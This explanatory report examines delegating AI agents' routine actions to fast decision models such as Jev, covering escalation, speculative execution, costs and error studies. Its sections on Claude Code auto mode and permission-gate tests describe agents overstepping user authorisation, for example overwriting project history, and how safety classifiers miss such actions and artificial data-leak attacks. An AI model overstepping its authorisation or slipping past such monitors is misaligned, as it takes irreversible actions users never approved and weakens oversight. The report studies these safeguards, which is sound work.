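# Trusting a fast learned policy with an AI agent's routine actions when the large model does not check each step

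## What is a fast policy, and what does it take over from the large model?

An AI agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until a task ends. In most agents, one large language model makes all of these choices. A fast policy is a small or cheap learned model that maps the current situation directly to an action. Developers use it for recurring choices and leave the exceptions to the large model, so tasks finish sooner and cost less. However, the agent's most capable model no longer considers every action before the agent takes it, a safeguard that the older design provided as a by-product.

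### The agent loop and its routine steps

Each turn of the loop is a step, which consists of choosing one action and executing it. The steps and results of one task make up its trajectory. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the acting model receives the goal, the history so far and the current observation at each step, then selects one of the valid actions. The program executes that action and adds the result to the history, and the next step begins.

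In an invented example, an agent at an online shop's refund desk handles 1,000 requests a day. Each request takes 20 steps, such as reading the customer's message, finding the order, looking up the delivery date, deciding which return rule applies, paying or declining, writing the reply, and closing the ticket. The agent therefore takes 20,000 steps a day.

When a large model chooses every step, each of those steps waits for it to write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the last. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, puts the response time of the most capable models at 3 to 329 seconds. The steps mostly cannot overlap, because each needs the result of the one before, so even at three seconds per step, a twenty-step refund takes a minute. The input also grows, so that by the twentieth step the model is reading the results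 of the previous nineteen, and the provider charges for every token. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol, one of its larger models, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written.

Much of this expense goes on small decisions. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, gives some typical ones: whether to retry or stop, which tool to use next, and whether an output passes. A step is routine when its situation is common and the developer expects the fast policy to pick the right action. At the refund desk, looking up an order by the number the customer has just typed is routine, but working out whether the courier or the customer tore a returned wedding dress is not. The developer's expectation is about a kind of step, and a particular step of that kind can still turn out to be unusual.

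Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, estimated how much of an agent's work is routine. They examined three open-source agents and judged that a specialised small model could reliably handle about 60% of the large model's calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. In Cradle, they counted repetitive click sequences as replaceable and left unexpected software states to the large model. They based these figures on what each agent uses its model for and did not test the replacement, so the figures show only how much of the work looks routine to an informed reader.

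### Who acts and who checks

A developer with a fast policy can divide the work in four ways, two of which involve escalation or auditing. Escalation means passing a step from the fast policy to the large model or to a person. Auditing means reviewing actions after they have been carried out, usually by checking a sample.

| Arrangement | Who picks the action | When the large model looks at it |
|---|---|---|
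| Large model throughout | Large model | Before every action |
| Propose and check | Fast policy | Before every action |
| Act and escalate | Fast policy, or the large model on escalated steps | Before escalated actions only |
| Act and audit | Fast policy | After the action, on a sample |

Propose-and-check keeps the large model's scrutiny, but each check is a call to that model, so any time saved depends on techniques such as speculative execution, in which the program works ahead while the check runs. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has let developers use a related kind of check, in which a model approves or denies certain tool requests and developers pay for the extra tokens.

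Trust becomes an issue under act-and-escalate and act-and-audit because a wrong action can take effect before a more capable model checks it. The two are easy to combine. The refund desk, for example, can escalate doubtful steps and audit a sample of the rest.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a working act-and-escalate system for mobile-phone customer support. A controller updates a record of the conversation's state with each new message. If the state determines what to send, such as a stock question or a command to enable roaming, the controller sends it without calling the large model. If the customer asks something outside the script, such as where to find a setting, the large model receives the whole conversation and answers. The controller therefore has to be right only about the turns it handles itself. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends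 a similar split, with small models as the default and large ones as the fallback for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements. Following that advice requires a way to tell safety-critical steps from ordinary ones before choosing a model.

The Bellman controller calls the large model when its rules don't determine a reply. With a learned fast policy, the program usually escalates a step to the large model when the policy's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the action it picks, falls below a threshold. Suppose the refund desk sets the threshold at 0.95 and the policy has to choose among three return rules. If it gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the program applies the first rule at once. If it gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the large model decides.

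Coverage is the share of steps that the fast policy executes without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those steps. At the invented refund desk, the fast policy executes 14,000 of the 20,000 daily steps and escalates the rest, so its coverage is 70%. Its selective risk is 0.4%, or 56 wrong actions a day. All 56 are confident errors, meaning that the policy's confidence was above the threshold, so they were not escalated. A higher threshold would lower coverage. Whether it would also remove many of the 56 errors depends on calibration, which is how closely the policy's stated confidence matches the share of its choices that prove right.

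### Three ways to obtain a fast policy

The large model's own past work is one source. Every call it has answered is an example of a situation and the action it chose there, and Belcak and colleagues set out six steps for turning such records into a small model:

1. Log the agent's calls, apart from those that talk directly to the user, with their inputs, outputs and tool use.
2. Collect some 10,000 to 100,000 examples and strip out personal and other sensitive data.
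3. Group the calls by similarity to find the tasks that recur.
4. Pick a candidate small model for each recurring task.
5. Train it on that task's examples, in some cases by having it imitate the large model's outputs.
6. Retrain it periodically on new data, along with the component that decides which model gets which call.

They argue that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. Long prompts and strict output formats already restrict the large model to a few tasks, so a small model trained for those tasks would be enough.

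One objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, so it might do better on any task, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can train the small model for its task, and that agents break complex problems into pieces too simple for general understanding to matter much. The second reply is weaker, because a step with only three options can still be hard if the right one depends on what has to happen five steps later. Another objection is that a small model may not save money, since a provider that serves one general model to everybody keeps its machines busy, while a company with its own small model may not. Belcak and colleagues concede that this is unresolved. A fast policy that learns from logs also copies the large model's mistakes. They suggest filtering the examples by whether the whole workflow succeeded, which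 removes some of the bad ones.

A developer can also get quick decisions out of an existing language model without training it at all. Before such a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The developer labels the permitted actions A, B and C, asks for a label, and reads the probabilities of those three labels at the first position of the answer. If q(A), q(B) and q(C) are those probabilities, the confidence in A is

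q(A) / (q(A) + q(B) + q(C)),

and the program takes the action with the highest value. The model writes no explanation and does no reasoning on the page, so one pass through the network is enough. Some made-up numbers show a quirk of the method. If the three labels have probabilities of 0.54, 0.03 and 0.03, the confidence in A comes out at 0.90, although the model had put 40% of its probability on tokens that were none of the permitted answers.

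Liu and colleagues used this readout on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, without changing its weights. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a round of training in *General Decision Models*. They let a model reason at length, recorded the probabilities it gave the options at the end, and trained it to produce those probabilities at the first token. The training did not need correct answers or a stronger teacher. Their 4-billion-parameter model answers a typical query in about 60 milliseconds, and their 27-billion-parameter model takes about 110.

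The easiest option is to rent a ready-made decision model, which returns a choice among given options with probabilities and writes no text. The company needs no logs or machines of its own, and the provider pools demand from many customers, so the objection about idle hardware is much weaker. However, the model has not been trained on the refund desk's own history.

### Jev and its rivals

The first widely used decision model was Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI released on 14 September 2026. A developer sends it a "state", such as a customer record or the history of a task, together with one or more questions. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three types:

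- A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul" (from "Bernoulli"), returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. "The customer has attached a photo of the damage" would be one.
- A choice question returns one of the options supplied, with a probability for each of them and a confidence score.
- A score question returns a position on a scale whose levels the developer has described, for instance how urgent a complaint is.

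In an agent loop, Jev picks each action by answering a choice question whose options are the actions available at that step. The other two question types are better suited to sorting and checking. Jev evaluates all the questions in parallel, so twenty take about as long as one.

Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds and its price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with output free. A rough estimate for the refund desk assumes that each step involves reading 5,000 tokens and that the large model writes 200 when it acts. Using GPT-6 Sol at every step would cost $240 a day at the listed prices. If Jev reads all 20,000 steps and escalates 6,000 of them to Sol, the total is about $76, including $4.20 for Jev. Discounts for repeated input would lower both totals. A refund that took 60 seconds would take between 19 and 28. Escalated steps account for nearly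 all of the remaining cost and most of the remaining time, so a company could save more by escalating fewer steps.

Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", which is true only of the form of its answers. Jev can only return values of a kind that the developer has defined, so unlike a model that writes free text, it cannot name a tool that does not exist or put words where the program expects a number. It can still choose a valid option that is wrong, such as "pay the refund" when the return period ended a month ago. Liu and colleagues report such an error from a simulated household, where decision models that had to put a heated mug on a side table often put it down cold. On the broad question set that Duan and colleagues assembled, Jev was right 78% of the time. If the right action is missing from the list of options, a model that must pick from the list will pick a wrong one,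 unless the developer has included "none of these".

Jev also doesn't give reasons. Willison calls this a step back towards black-box machine learning. If Jev marks a message as spam, nobody can ask which part of the message led to that decision. A large model's explanation of its own decision may be unreliable, but a reviewer can at least read it. After a Jev step, the reviewer has only the state, the options and some numbers.

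Competitors arrived within weeks. OpenAI opened a test version of its Decisions API, which runs on the small model GPT-6 Luna, on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training an open 9-billion-parameter model, and Smith reports that its input price matches Jev's to the tenth of a cent. Perplexity, the AI search company, published the weights of its Decider v1.2, so anyone can run it. Google followed on 11 November with a service that, according to *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026), evaluates up to 1,000 questions in one pass.

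In October, more than a quarter of the AI requests that passed through the router of Vercel, a web-hosting company, went to decision models, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026). That figure includes every use, such as spam filters and search rankings, and does not show how many of the answers an agent carried out unchecked.

### What "trusted" has to mean

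Trusting a fast policy requires that its errors are rare, that a person or another system notices them in time, and that the damage they cause is bounded. A policy can meet some of these requirements but not others.

The fast policy's total of 56 wrong actions a day is little guide to how much accuracy the company gave up, because the large model makes mistakes on routine steps too. If the large model would have erred on 0.3% of the same 14,000 steps, the refund desk would have had 42 wrong actions a day before the switch, and the fast policy adds 14.

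How quickly an error must be caught depends on the action. A wrong tag on a ticket can wait for the weekly audit. A payment to the wrong account may be an irreversible action, one whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo, so an audit the next morning would be too late. For such actions, the company needs a monitor, a separate check on actions or results while the task runs, and it must be able to stop the payment before it is sent.

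Bounded damage is the only demand that a company can partly meet without knowing anything about the model. If the program blocks any refund above $50 unless a person approves it, 56 wrong refunds a day cost at most $2,800, whatever caused the fast policy to make them. If the same mistake recurs every day for a month before anyone notices, the loss could reach $84,000.

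## Can the large model check every step and still save time?

A developer can save some time while leaving every decision to the large model by using speculative execution, a technique borrowed from processor design. The fast policy predicts the large model's choice, and the program starts on the predicted action while the large model is still working. The program keeps the result if the large model chooses the same action and discards it otherwise. This usually saves less time than delegation would, and it does not make the large model's calls any cheaper.

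### How a correct guess saves time

At the refund desk, a single step would run like this:

1. A customer types an order number, and the program sends the conversation to both models at once.
2. After 0.3 seconds the fast policy guesses that the next action is to look up that order, and the program launches the lookup.
3. After 3 seconds the large model returns its own choice.
4. If the large model chose the same lookup with the same order number, the program uses the result it already has. Otherwise it drops that result and carries out the large model's choice.

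Let L be the large model's delay, F the fast policy's delay and T the time the action itself takes. Without guessing, a step takes L + T. After a correct guess, the action finishes at F + T, but the program cannot move on until the large model has confirmed it at L, so the step takes whichever of L and F + T is longer. The time saved is therefore

(L + T) − max(L, F + T) = min(T, L − F),

which is also the formula that Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, give for this kind of guess. A wrong guess costs no time, because the large model was working anyway. If a share p of the guesses is correct, the expected share of time saved is

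p × min(T, L − F) / (L + T).

Suppose the large model takes L = 3 seconds per decision, the fast policy takes F = 0.3 seconds, a lookup takes 1 second, and 55% of guesses are correct. Each correct guess saves 1 second, which cuts the average step by 14%, from 4 seconds to 3.45. A twenty-step refund then takes 69 seconds instead of 80. A faster guesser would not help, because the lookup already finishes before the large model does. Even perfect guesses would leave the refund at 60 seconds, because the large model must still make twenty 3-second decisions in sequence. Under the delegation described earlier, where the fast policy reads every step and escalates six of the twenty, the same refund would take about 44 seconds.

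The saving is largest when the action takes about as long as the large model's decision. Even then it cannot exceed half the total time, because the program can at best run the two at the same time.

In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player considered its move with high reasoning effort, a low-effort GPT-5 guessed three likely moves, and the other player began working on a reply to each. The guesses included the actual move 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. The paper's headline figures, up to 55% of next actions predicted and up to 20% less delay, come from these games. The guessers predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls to the shop's systems in a simulated online shop, and up to 46% of the calls on questions that required Wikipedia searches. In these two tests, Ye and colleagues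 measured only the accuracy of the guesses.

Their analysis also caps the time saved at 50%. The program guesses one call ahead and does not guess again while a correctly guessed call is running, so calls can at best run in pairs. If guesses were instant, the saving would be p/(1 + p), where p is the hit rate, or 35% at the chess hit rate. The measured saving was lower partly because low-effort GPT-5 takes time to guess, and partly because a correct guess saved little time when the resulting position was easy.

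### Better guesses and longer rounds

One way to save more time is to guess more accurately. Li and colleagues point out that a guesser with no memory predicts no better after 500 customer conversations than after none. They gave their guesser a table of which actions tend to follow which, a store of similar past episodes, and a list of its own recurring mistakes. The share of correct guesses rose from 12.7% to 19.9% on a customer-service test, and from 16.3% to 40.0% in a simulated household, where the guesser predicted what the environment would return.

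In a live run on Wikipedia questions, 40% of the guesses were correct, but the agent saved only 892 of 19,024 seconds, or less than 5%. The large model typically took 4.9 seconds and the guesser 1.7, so a correct guess typically gave the agent a head start of about 3 seconds. The gain was larger at later steps, where the large model took longer.

In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for the large model at every step by having it check several steps at once. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the past actions of a 32-billion-parameter one, which raised agreement between the two from 2–25% to 64–75%, depending on the test. In each round, the small model proposes a few actions in a row, trying each in a copy of the environment to see the result before proposing the next. The large model then decides, in parallel, what it would do in each of the resulting situations.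 The program keeps the proposals before the first disagreement and uses the large model's action at that point.

On a simulated telecom help desk with two proposals per round, the first proposal survived in 64% of rounds and both survived in 35%. Rounds cut short by the end of a task cost 0.11 actions on average, so a round produced

1 + 0.64 + 0.35 − 0.11 = 1.88 actions.

The agent finished its tasks 1.58 times as fast, which implies that a round took about 1.19 times as long as one ordinary decision. Across all tests with the smallest guesser, the agent was 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast, saving 9% to 39% of the time.

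This method works best when the delay comes from the model's thinking rather than from its tools. When Xu and colleagues added five seconds to every tool call, the speed-up fell to 1.20 on the telecom test and 1.02 on a test of multi-turn tool use, because the small model has to wait for each tool before proposing its next step. Launching a lookup early helps when tools are slow, but saves no time when the lookup is instant.

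### Which actions can start early

A wrong guess is harmless only if the program can discard it. An unwanted order lookup changes nothing, but an unwanted refund has already left the account by the time the large model's output shows the mistake. Ye and colleagues therefore start an action early only if it has no outside effect or the program can undo it, which excludes actions such as deleting records and placing orders.

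Li and colleagues enforce this with a fixed whitelist of read-only action types, which they drew up for each test from the description of the available tools. The program launches a guess only if its type is on the list. Otherwise, it waits for the large model. It uses an early result only if the large model chooses the same action with exactly the same parameters, since looking up the wrong order doesn't help.

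The refund desk's whitelist would include order, delivery and return-rule lookups, but not paying, writing to the customer or closing the ticket. If 16 of the 20 steps were on the list, guessing would save 8.8 seconds per refund instead of 11. The program can also guess the *result* of a slow action and start the large model's next decision from that guess. This needs no whitelist, because only another call to the large model starts early.

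Whitelists work well for tools that always do the same kind of thing. They are much less reliable for shell commands, the typed instructions that programming agents use to control a computer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. The same command can remove files that the computer can regenerate in one project and delete the source code and its history in another, because the projects' instruction files are written differently.

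A program can try such commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that it can restore afterwards. Wu and colleagues do this with the network switched off, because restoring the copy cannot undo anything sent outside it. An agent could therefore try a file edit early in a sandbox, but not a bank transfer.

### What the guarantee covers

With exact matching, every action that takes effect is the one the large model chose in that situation. Xu and colleagues replayed all 938 speculative task runs whose decisions they compared with those of other runs, and found this was true of every action.

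The guarantee does not cover the whole trajectory. When Xu and colleagues ran the large model alone twice, it made identical decisions on every task. With guessing switched on, its decisions matched the solo run's on 95.5% and 82.8% of tasks in two planning tests, 34.2% in the multi-turn tool test, and 1.3% at the telecom help desk. The main cause is rounding, which varies slightly depending on which requests the chips process together. Over a long chain of reasoning, a tiny difference can change a word and then a decision, and every later step then starts from a different situation. Processing the checks one at a time raised the matches on a telecom sample from 0 to 8 out of 20, so grouping was not the only cause.

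The different trajectories were not noticeably worse. In 16 comparisons on the two tests with tools, the number of solved tasks rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three. No change was larger than three tasks. Ye and colleagues call their method "lossless", which on this evidence is accurate for each action and roughly true of success rates, but the sequence of actions can differ.

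The guarantee also doesn't make the large model more accurate. If the large model would have made 42 mistakes a day on the refund desk's routine steps, as in the earlier example, about 42 still occur. When both models pick the same wrong return rule, the program applies it. When the fast policy is right and the large model is wrong, the program discards the fast policy's answer.

This arrangement also costs more than delegation. The refund desk would still pay $240 a day for the large model, plus $4.20 for Jev's guesses, instead of about $76 in total. Checking ahead can also increase the large model's bill. On the telecom test, Xu and colleagues' system generated 16% more text than the large model did alone.

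### Accepting a guess that is good enough

Exact matching rejects many guesses that would have worked. Two web searches can be worded differently and find the same page. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, therefore stopped comparing actions in their system for research agents, which mostly search the web and open pages. Instead, the large model receives the proposed action and answers yes or no to whether the agent is making progress. The program computes

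score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and executes the proposal if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the large model reasons through the step and chooses an action itself. The check is quick because the large model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first.

Zhong and colleagues set the threshold so that about 20% of steps went back to full reasoning. With the shortcut, their agents ran 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast as without it, about twice as fast on average, with similar accuracy. On one set of research questions, the agent answered 63.1% correctly with or without the shortcut, but took 42% less time with it.

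The larger gain comes with a weaker guarantee, because the large model only accepts each action in a quick check and might have chosen a different one after reasoning. The instructions for the check tell the model to reject repetition, unsupported answers and drifting off the subject, but they do not mention harm. That matters little for an agent that reads web pages, but a refund that helps close a ticket can still go to the wrong person. A developer who used this method for payments would need to ask the model a different question and test the threshold again.

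### A cheap screen for every action

A developer can screen each action with a classifier that uses little compute, instead of having the large model decide each step again. The classifier lets most actions through and sends doubtful ones to a slower check. The best-documented example is the auto mode of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In auto mode, a large model chooses the actions, and the classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each command. Its published error rates therefore come from checking a capable agent's actions, and a fast policy may make different mistakes.

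Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier model that checks only some of the agent's actions. It does not check tools that only read or search, or edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. For other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the output is block, the same model reviews the same input again and reasons before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

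Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work by its own staff. It measured misses both on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Check | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real overstepping actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

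The slower check raises the miss rate because it re-examines only the actions the filter has blocked, so it can release an action but cannot catch one the filter allowed. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

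Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Of the actions that overstepped, 81.0% went through. This was partly because edits inside the project skip the classifier, but the classifier also let through 70.3% of the oversteps that reached it. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, so the figures are not everyday miss rates, but they do show that the screening is weakest where the instructions are vague.

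Later results were better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each had one clearly dangerous command slipped into their sessions. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. On artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

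Giving the checking model more information about an action's effects seems to help a good deal. Wu and colleagues ran each command in their sandbox, gave a checking model a summary of what had changed, and only then kept or reversed the result. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. When the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool that the command called, the rates were 7.8% for their system and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others.

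A screen would preserve much of a fast policy's speed. If the fast policy and the filter each took 0.3 seconds at the refund desk, and 8.5% of steps needed a further 3-second check, choosing and screening an action would take 0.86 seconds on average, compared with 3 for the large model. But auto mode screens for dangerous or unauthorised actions. Applying the wrong return rule to an ordinary refund is neither, so this kind of screen would not be checking for that error.

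### What is lost without a check on each step

With exact matching, the agent runs the large model's action whenever the two models disagree. At Xu and colleagues' telecom help desk, 36% of the small model's proposals differed from the large model's action, and without the check the agent would have carried out those proposals. Many might have been harmless, such as looking up two facts in the opposite order, but the system would have had no way to separate these from the mistakes.

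Ye and colleagues compared a fast model working with and without a large model on computer settings. The fast model adjusted one setting every second, and the slower large model could overwrite it every 10 to 15 seconds. With both models, the computer's response time settled at 30.26 milliseconds. The fast model alone quickly settled on a worse setting, with a response time of 36.24 milliseconds, and stayed there. Bad settings were easy to undo in this test because the large model could replace them, whereas a refund desk that stops checking before each payment can only try to get the money back.

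Without the large model's check on every step, the developer also loses a running measurement of the fast policy. While the large model decides every step, the program can track how often the two disagree, on which kinds of step, and whether the rate is rising. Each of the large model's decisions is also a new training example. Xu and colleagues started with an untrained guesser on the telecom test and retrained it on the large model's decisions as they came in, and agreement rose from 8% to 66%. When the fast policy acts alone, the log contains only its own choices, so the developer can't tell from it whether a refund made with 0.97 confidence was right.

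## Which routine decisions do fast policies get wrong?

On test questions with known answers, the fast policy Jev almost never picks the wrong tool. It errs much more often when it has to decide whether the agent should act at all, or when it has to combine several facts.

### Which tool, and whether to use one

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested Jev on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public collection of user requests and the functions, or tools, that a program could call in response. Jev chose the function that fitted the request in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions. Adding functions on unrelated subjects to the lists made almost no difference, with accuracy at 99.0% for two options and 98.7% for 64. None of the 29 wrong choices was an added function.

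In another 100 cases, Jev had to decide whether to call any function at all, and its accuracy fell to 52.0%. The margin of error for 100 cases is about ten points either way, but the drop is far larger. The wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted some of them.

Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, found a milder form of the same weakness on requests from the same collection. Li asked Jev whether each request needed a tool or whether the agent could answer directly. Jev was right in 78.7% of 300 cases. It missed only 4 of the 150 requests that needed a tool, but wrongly classified 60 of the other 150 as needing one. The two studies' results probably differ because the question was worded differently and the mix of cases was different. At the refund desk, this kind of error might mean looking up an order when a customer has only written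 to say thank you, which does almost no harm. It might also mean starting a refund for somebody who only asked how refunds work.

Large models also have trouble deciding when to ask the user first. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested general language models on 48 scenarios, each in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action and could answer that the agent should ask the user first. In the other, it had to carry out the task with tools. Every model chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. The second form also didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, which may explain part of the difference. Still, escalating a doubtful step to a large model does not guarantee that it will ask the user.

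### Options that are almost right

Wu and Lim wrote 60 scenarios to find out what makes a decision hard. They varied how many options Jev had and how close the wrong options were to being valid, which they measured by counting the facts about the situation or the policy that would have to change for a wrong action to become right. For example, suppose the refund desk's rules allow a refund only once the parcel is back, and a customer's parcel is still in transit. "Pay the refund" is one fact away from being right, because it would be right if the parcel were back. "Change the delivery address" would still be wrong in that case.

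Each scenario appeared with 10, 25 and 50 options, at four levels of closeness and in two wordings, which made 1,440 decisions. Jev got 208 of them wrong.

| Type of decision | Decisions | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: does the agent have the authority to go ahead? | 240 | 117 | 51.2% |
| Clarification: does it need to ask for missing information? | 240 | 75 | 68.8% |
| Completion: is the task finished? | 240 | 16 | 93.3% |
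| Retrieval, ordinary tool selection and workflow | 720 | 0 | 100% |

Risk and clarification scenarios account for 192 of the 208 errors. All the errors came from 21 of the 60 scenarios. Each scenario appeared 24 times in slightly different forms, so the exact percentages are based on fewer independent situations than the total number of cases. The difference between scenario types is much more certain, because Jev made no mistakes in any version of the retrieval, tool and workflow scenarios.

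Going from 10 to 50 options lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 82.5%. Adding two options that were each wrong because of a single fact lowered it by 5.6 points on average, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. When Wu and Lim left out the risk decisions, the effect of a longer list shrank to 2.7 points, which could be chance. Together with the BFCL result, this suggests that a long list does little harm when the agent only has to find the right tool, but more when it has to judge whether it may go ahead.

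A developer has to find the dangerous options by reading the rules for each action, not by looking for similar descriptions. Wu and Lim scored how closely the text of each wrong option resembled that of the right one. More than a fifth of the options that were nowhere near valid scored higher than the typical near-valid option. When Li filled the lists with the most similarly described tools, Jev's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 84.5%, but another model checked these requests and found that many had more than one suitable tool. When only one tool was suitable, Jev chose it 98.9% of the time. Jev can therefore tell similar tools apart, but has trouble with actions whose conditions are almost met.

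Wu and Lim also tried having Jev pick a category of tools first and then a tool within it. Jev always found the right tool once it had the right category, but it sometimes chose the wrong category. It was already nearly perfect on these questions when choosing from the whole list, so the extra step could improve little and gave it another chance to make a mistake.

### Similar accuracy, different damage

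Another of Wu and Lim's experiments shows why an error count can mislead. They used 240 further decisions with 25 options each, in which exactly one wrong option would have been right if a single fact had been different. In half of the decisions this option was a read, which only gathers information, and in the other half it was a write that the agent could not reverse. They held constant the right action, the number of options and the similarity of the descriptions.

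| Result | Near-valid option is a read | Near-valid option is a write |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Took an irreversible action wrongly | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Held back when it should have acted | 12.5% | 5.8% |

Jev made 19 errors in 120 decisions in one version and 20 in 120 in the other, but swapping the read for a write raised the number of wrong irreversible actions from 2 to 12. If each of these costs the refund desk $50 and each needless delay costs 50 cents of somebody's time, the errors would cost about $108 in the read version and about $604 in the write version, excluding three errors of other kinds.

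In an earlier, exploratory run, 60% of Jev's errors were delays, which suggested that it was too cautious. Wu and Lim dropped that claim after the 1,440-decision experiment, where they could identify only 11.5% of the errors as delays. The kind of error Jev makes seems to depend partly on the options available. A developer can prevent some errors by limiting those options, without retraining anything. If the program leaves "pay the refund" off the list until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, the fast policy cannot choose it too early.

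### Facts that have to be put together

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested Jev on invented logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev was always right about what had happened to a person on a particular day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. But when asked which projects the person belonged to at the end of the log, it started to make mistakes as soon as it had to combine two changes. With 16 changes, it was right 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. Nearly all its wrong answers would have been correct for the same person at an earlier date.

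Other people's entries caused the errors. When Yang and colleagues removed them, Jev combined all 16 changes correctly. When they put the person's entries in one block at the end and left the others in place, accuracy was 64%. It rose to 99% when they replaced the others with the same amount of ordinary essay text. Asking Jev to think step by step made no difference, since it has nowhere to write the steps down.

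A refund desk could have this problem when it asks how much a customer can still be refunded after an exchange, a partial return and a credit, with several similar orders in the same record. The program could calculate the balance and put it in the input. In Yang and colleagues' test, Jev answered every question correctly when given a correct one-line summary. But when the summary left out the latest change, Jev repeated the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases that offered it as an option, even though the log showed it was wrong. Whatever updates the summary therefore has to be reliable, because Jev can't be counted on to correct its mistakes.

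The large model Qwen3.8-27B did much better when it reasoned in writing first. In logs of up to 8,000 tokens, it correctly answered 96% of the questions with several changes, compared with 84% for Jev, and identified 95% of the outdated summaries, compared with 70% for Jev.

The same limit appeared in 738 questions from existing tests, which Yang and colleagues split into those Qwen could answer in one pass and those it could not. Jev was right on 97.5% of the first group and 74% of the second. Almost all of the gap between Jev and Qwen with reasoning came from a set of questions about policies, dates and rules with several steps, where Jev scored 73% and Qwen 99%. The desk might make this sort of decision hundreds of times a day when it checks whether a return is within a period that runs from delivery and is longer over Christmas.

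Jev does well on some tasks that seem to require reasoning and poorly on others. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that it solved 99% of questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The best-known question asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. With the possible prices listed, Jev could check each one against the question and choose $0.05 instead of $0.10, although such famous questions may also have been in its training data. In simple two-player games, it found the best reply 98% of the time when it knew the opponent's move. But on its own it completed only 31% of the games in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The paper's explanation is that Jev does well when the input contains enough information to judge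 the options. In a household game, the right next action may depend on consequences that the input does not describe.

### Specialist subjects and long inputs

In tests by Duan and colleagues, accuracy varied with the subject. The table compares Jev with the best text-writing model in each field. That is not always the same model, so the second column somewhat overstates how well any one text-writing model does overall.

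| Field | Jev | Best text-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Finance (59 questions) | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| Medicine | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Long documents | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| Factual accuracy of text | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| General knowledge | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Agents and tools | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Law | 71.3% | 78.2% |

Jev is furthest behind in law and medicine, where a model often needs specialist knowledge that is not in the input. Question difficulty also matters. In the agents category, the hardest set involved choosing the next step in an interface task. Jev was right 66.5% of the time, and the best text-writing model was right only 72.5% of the time.

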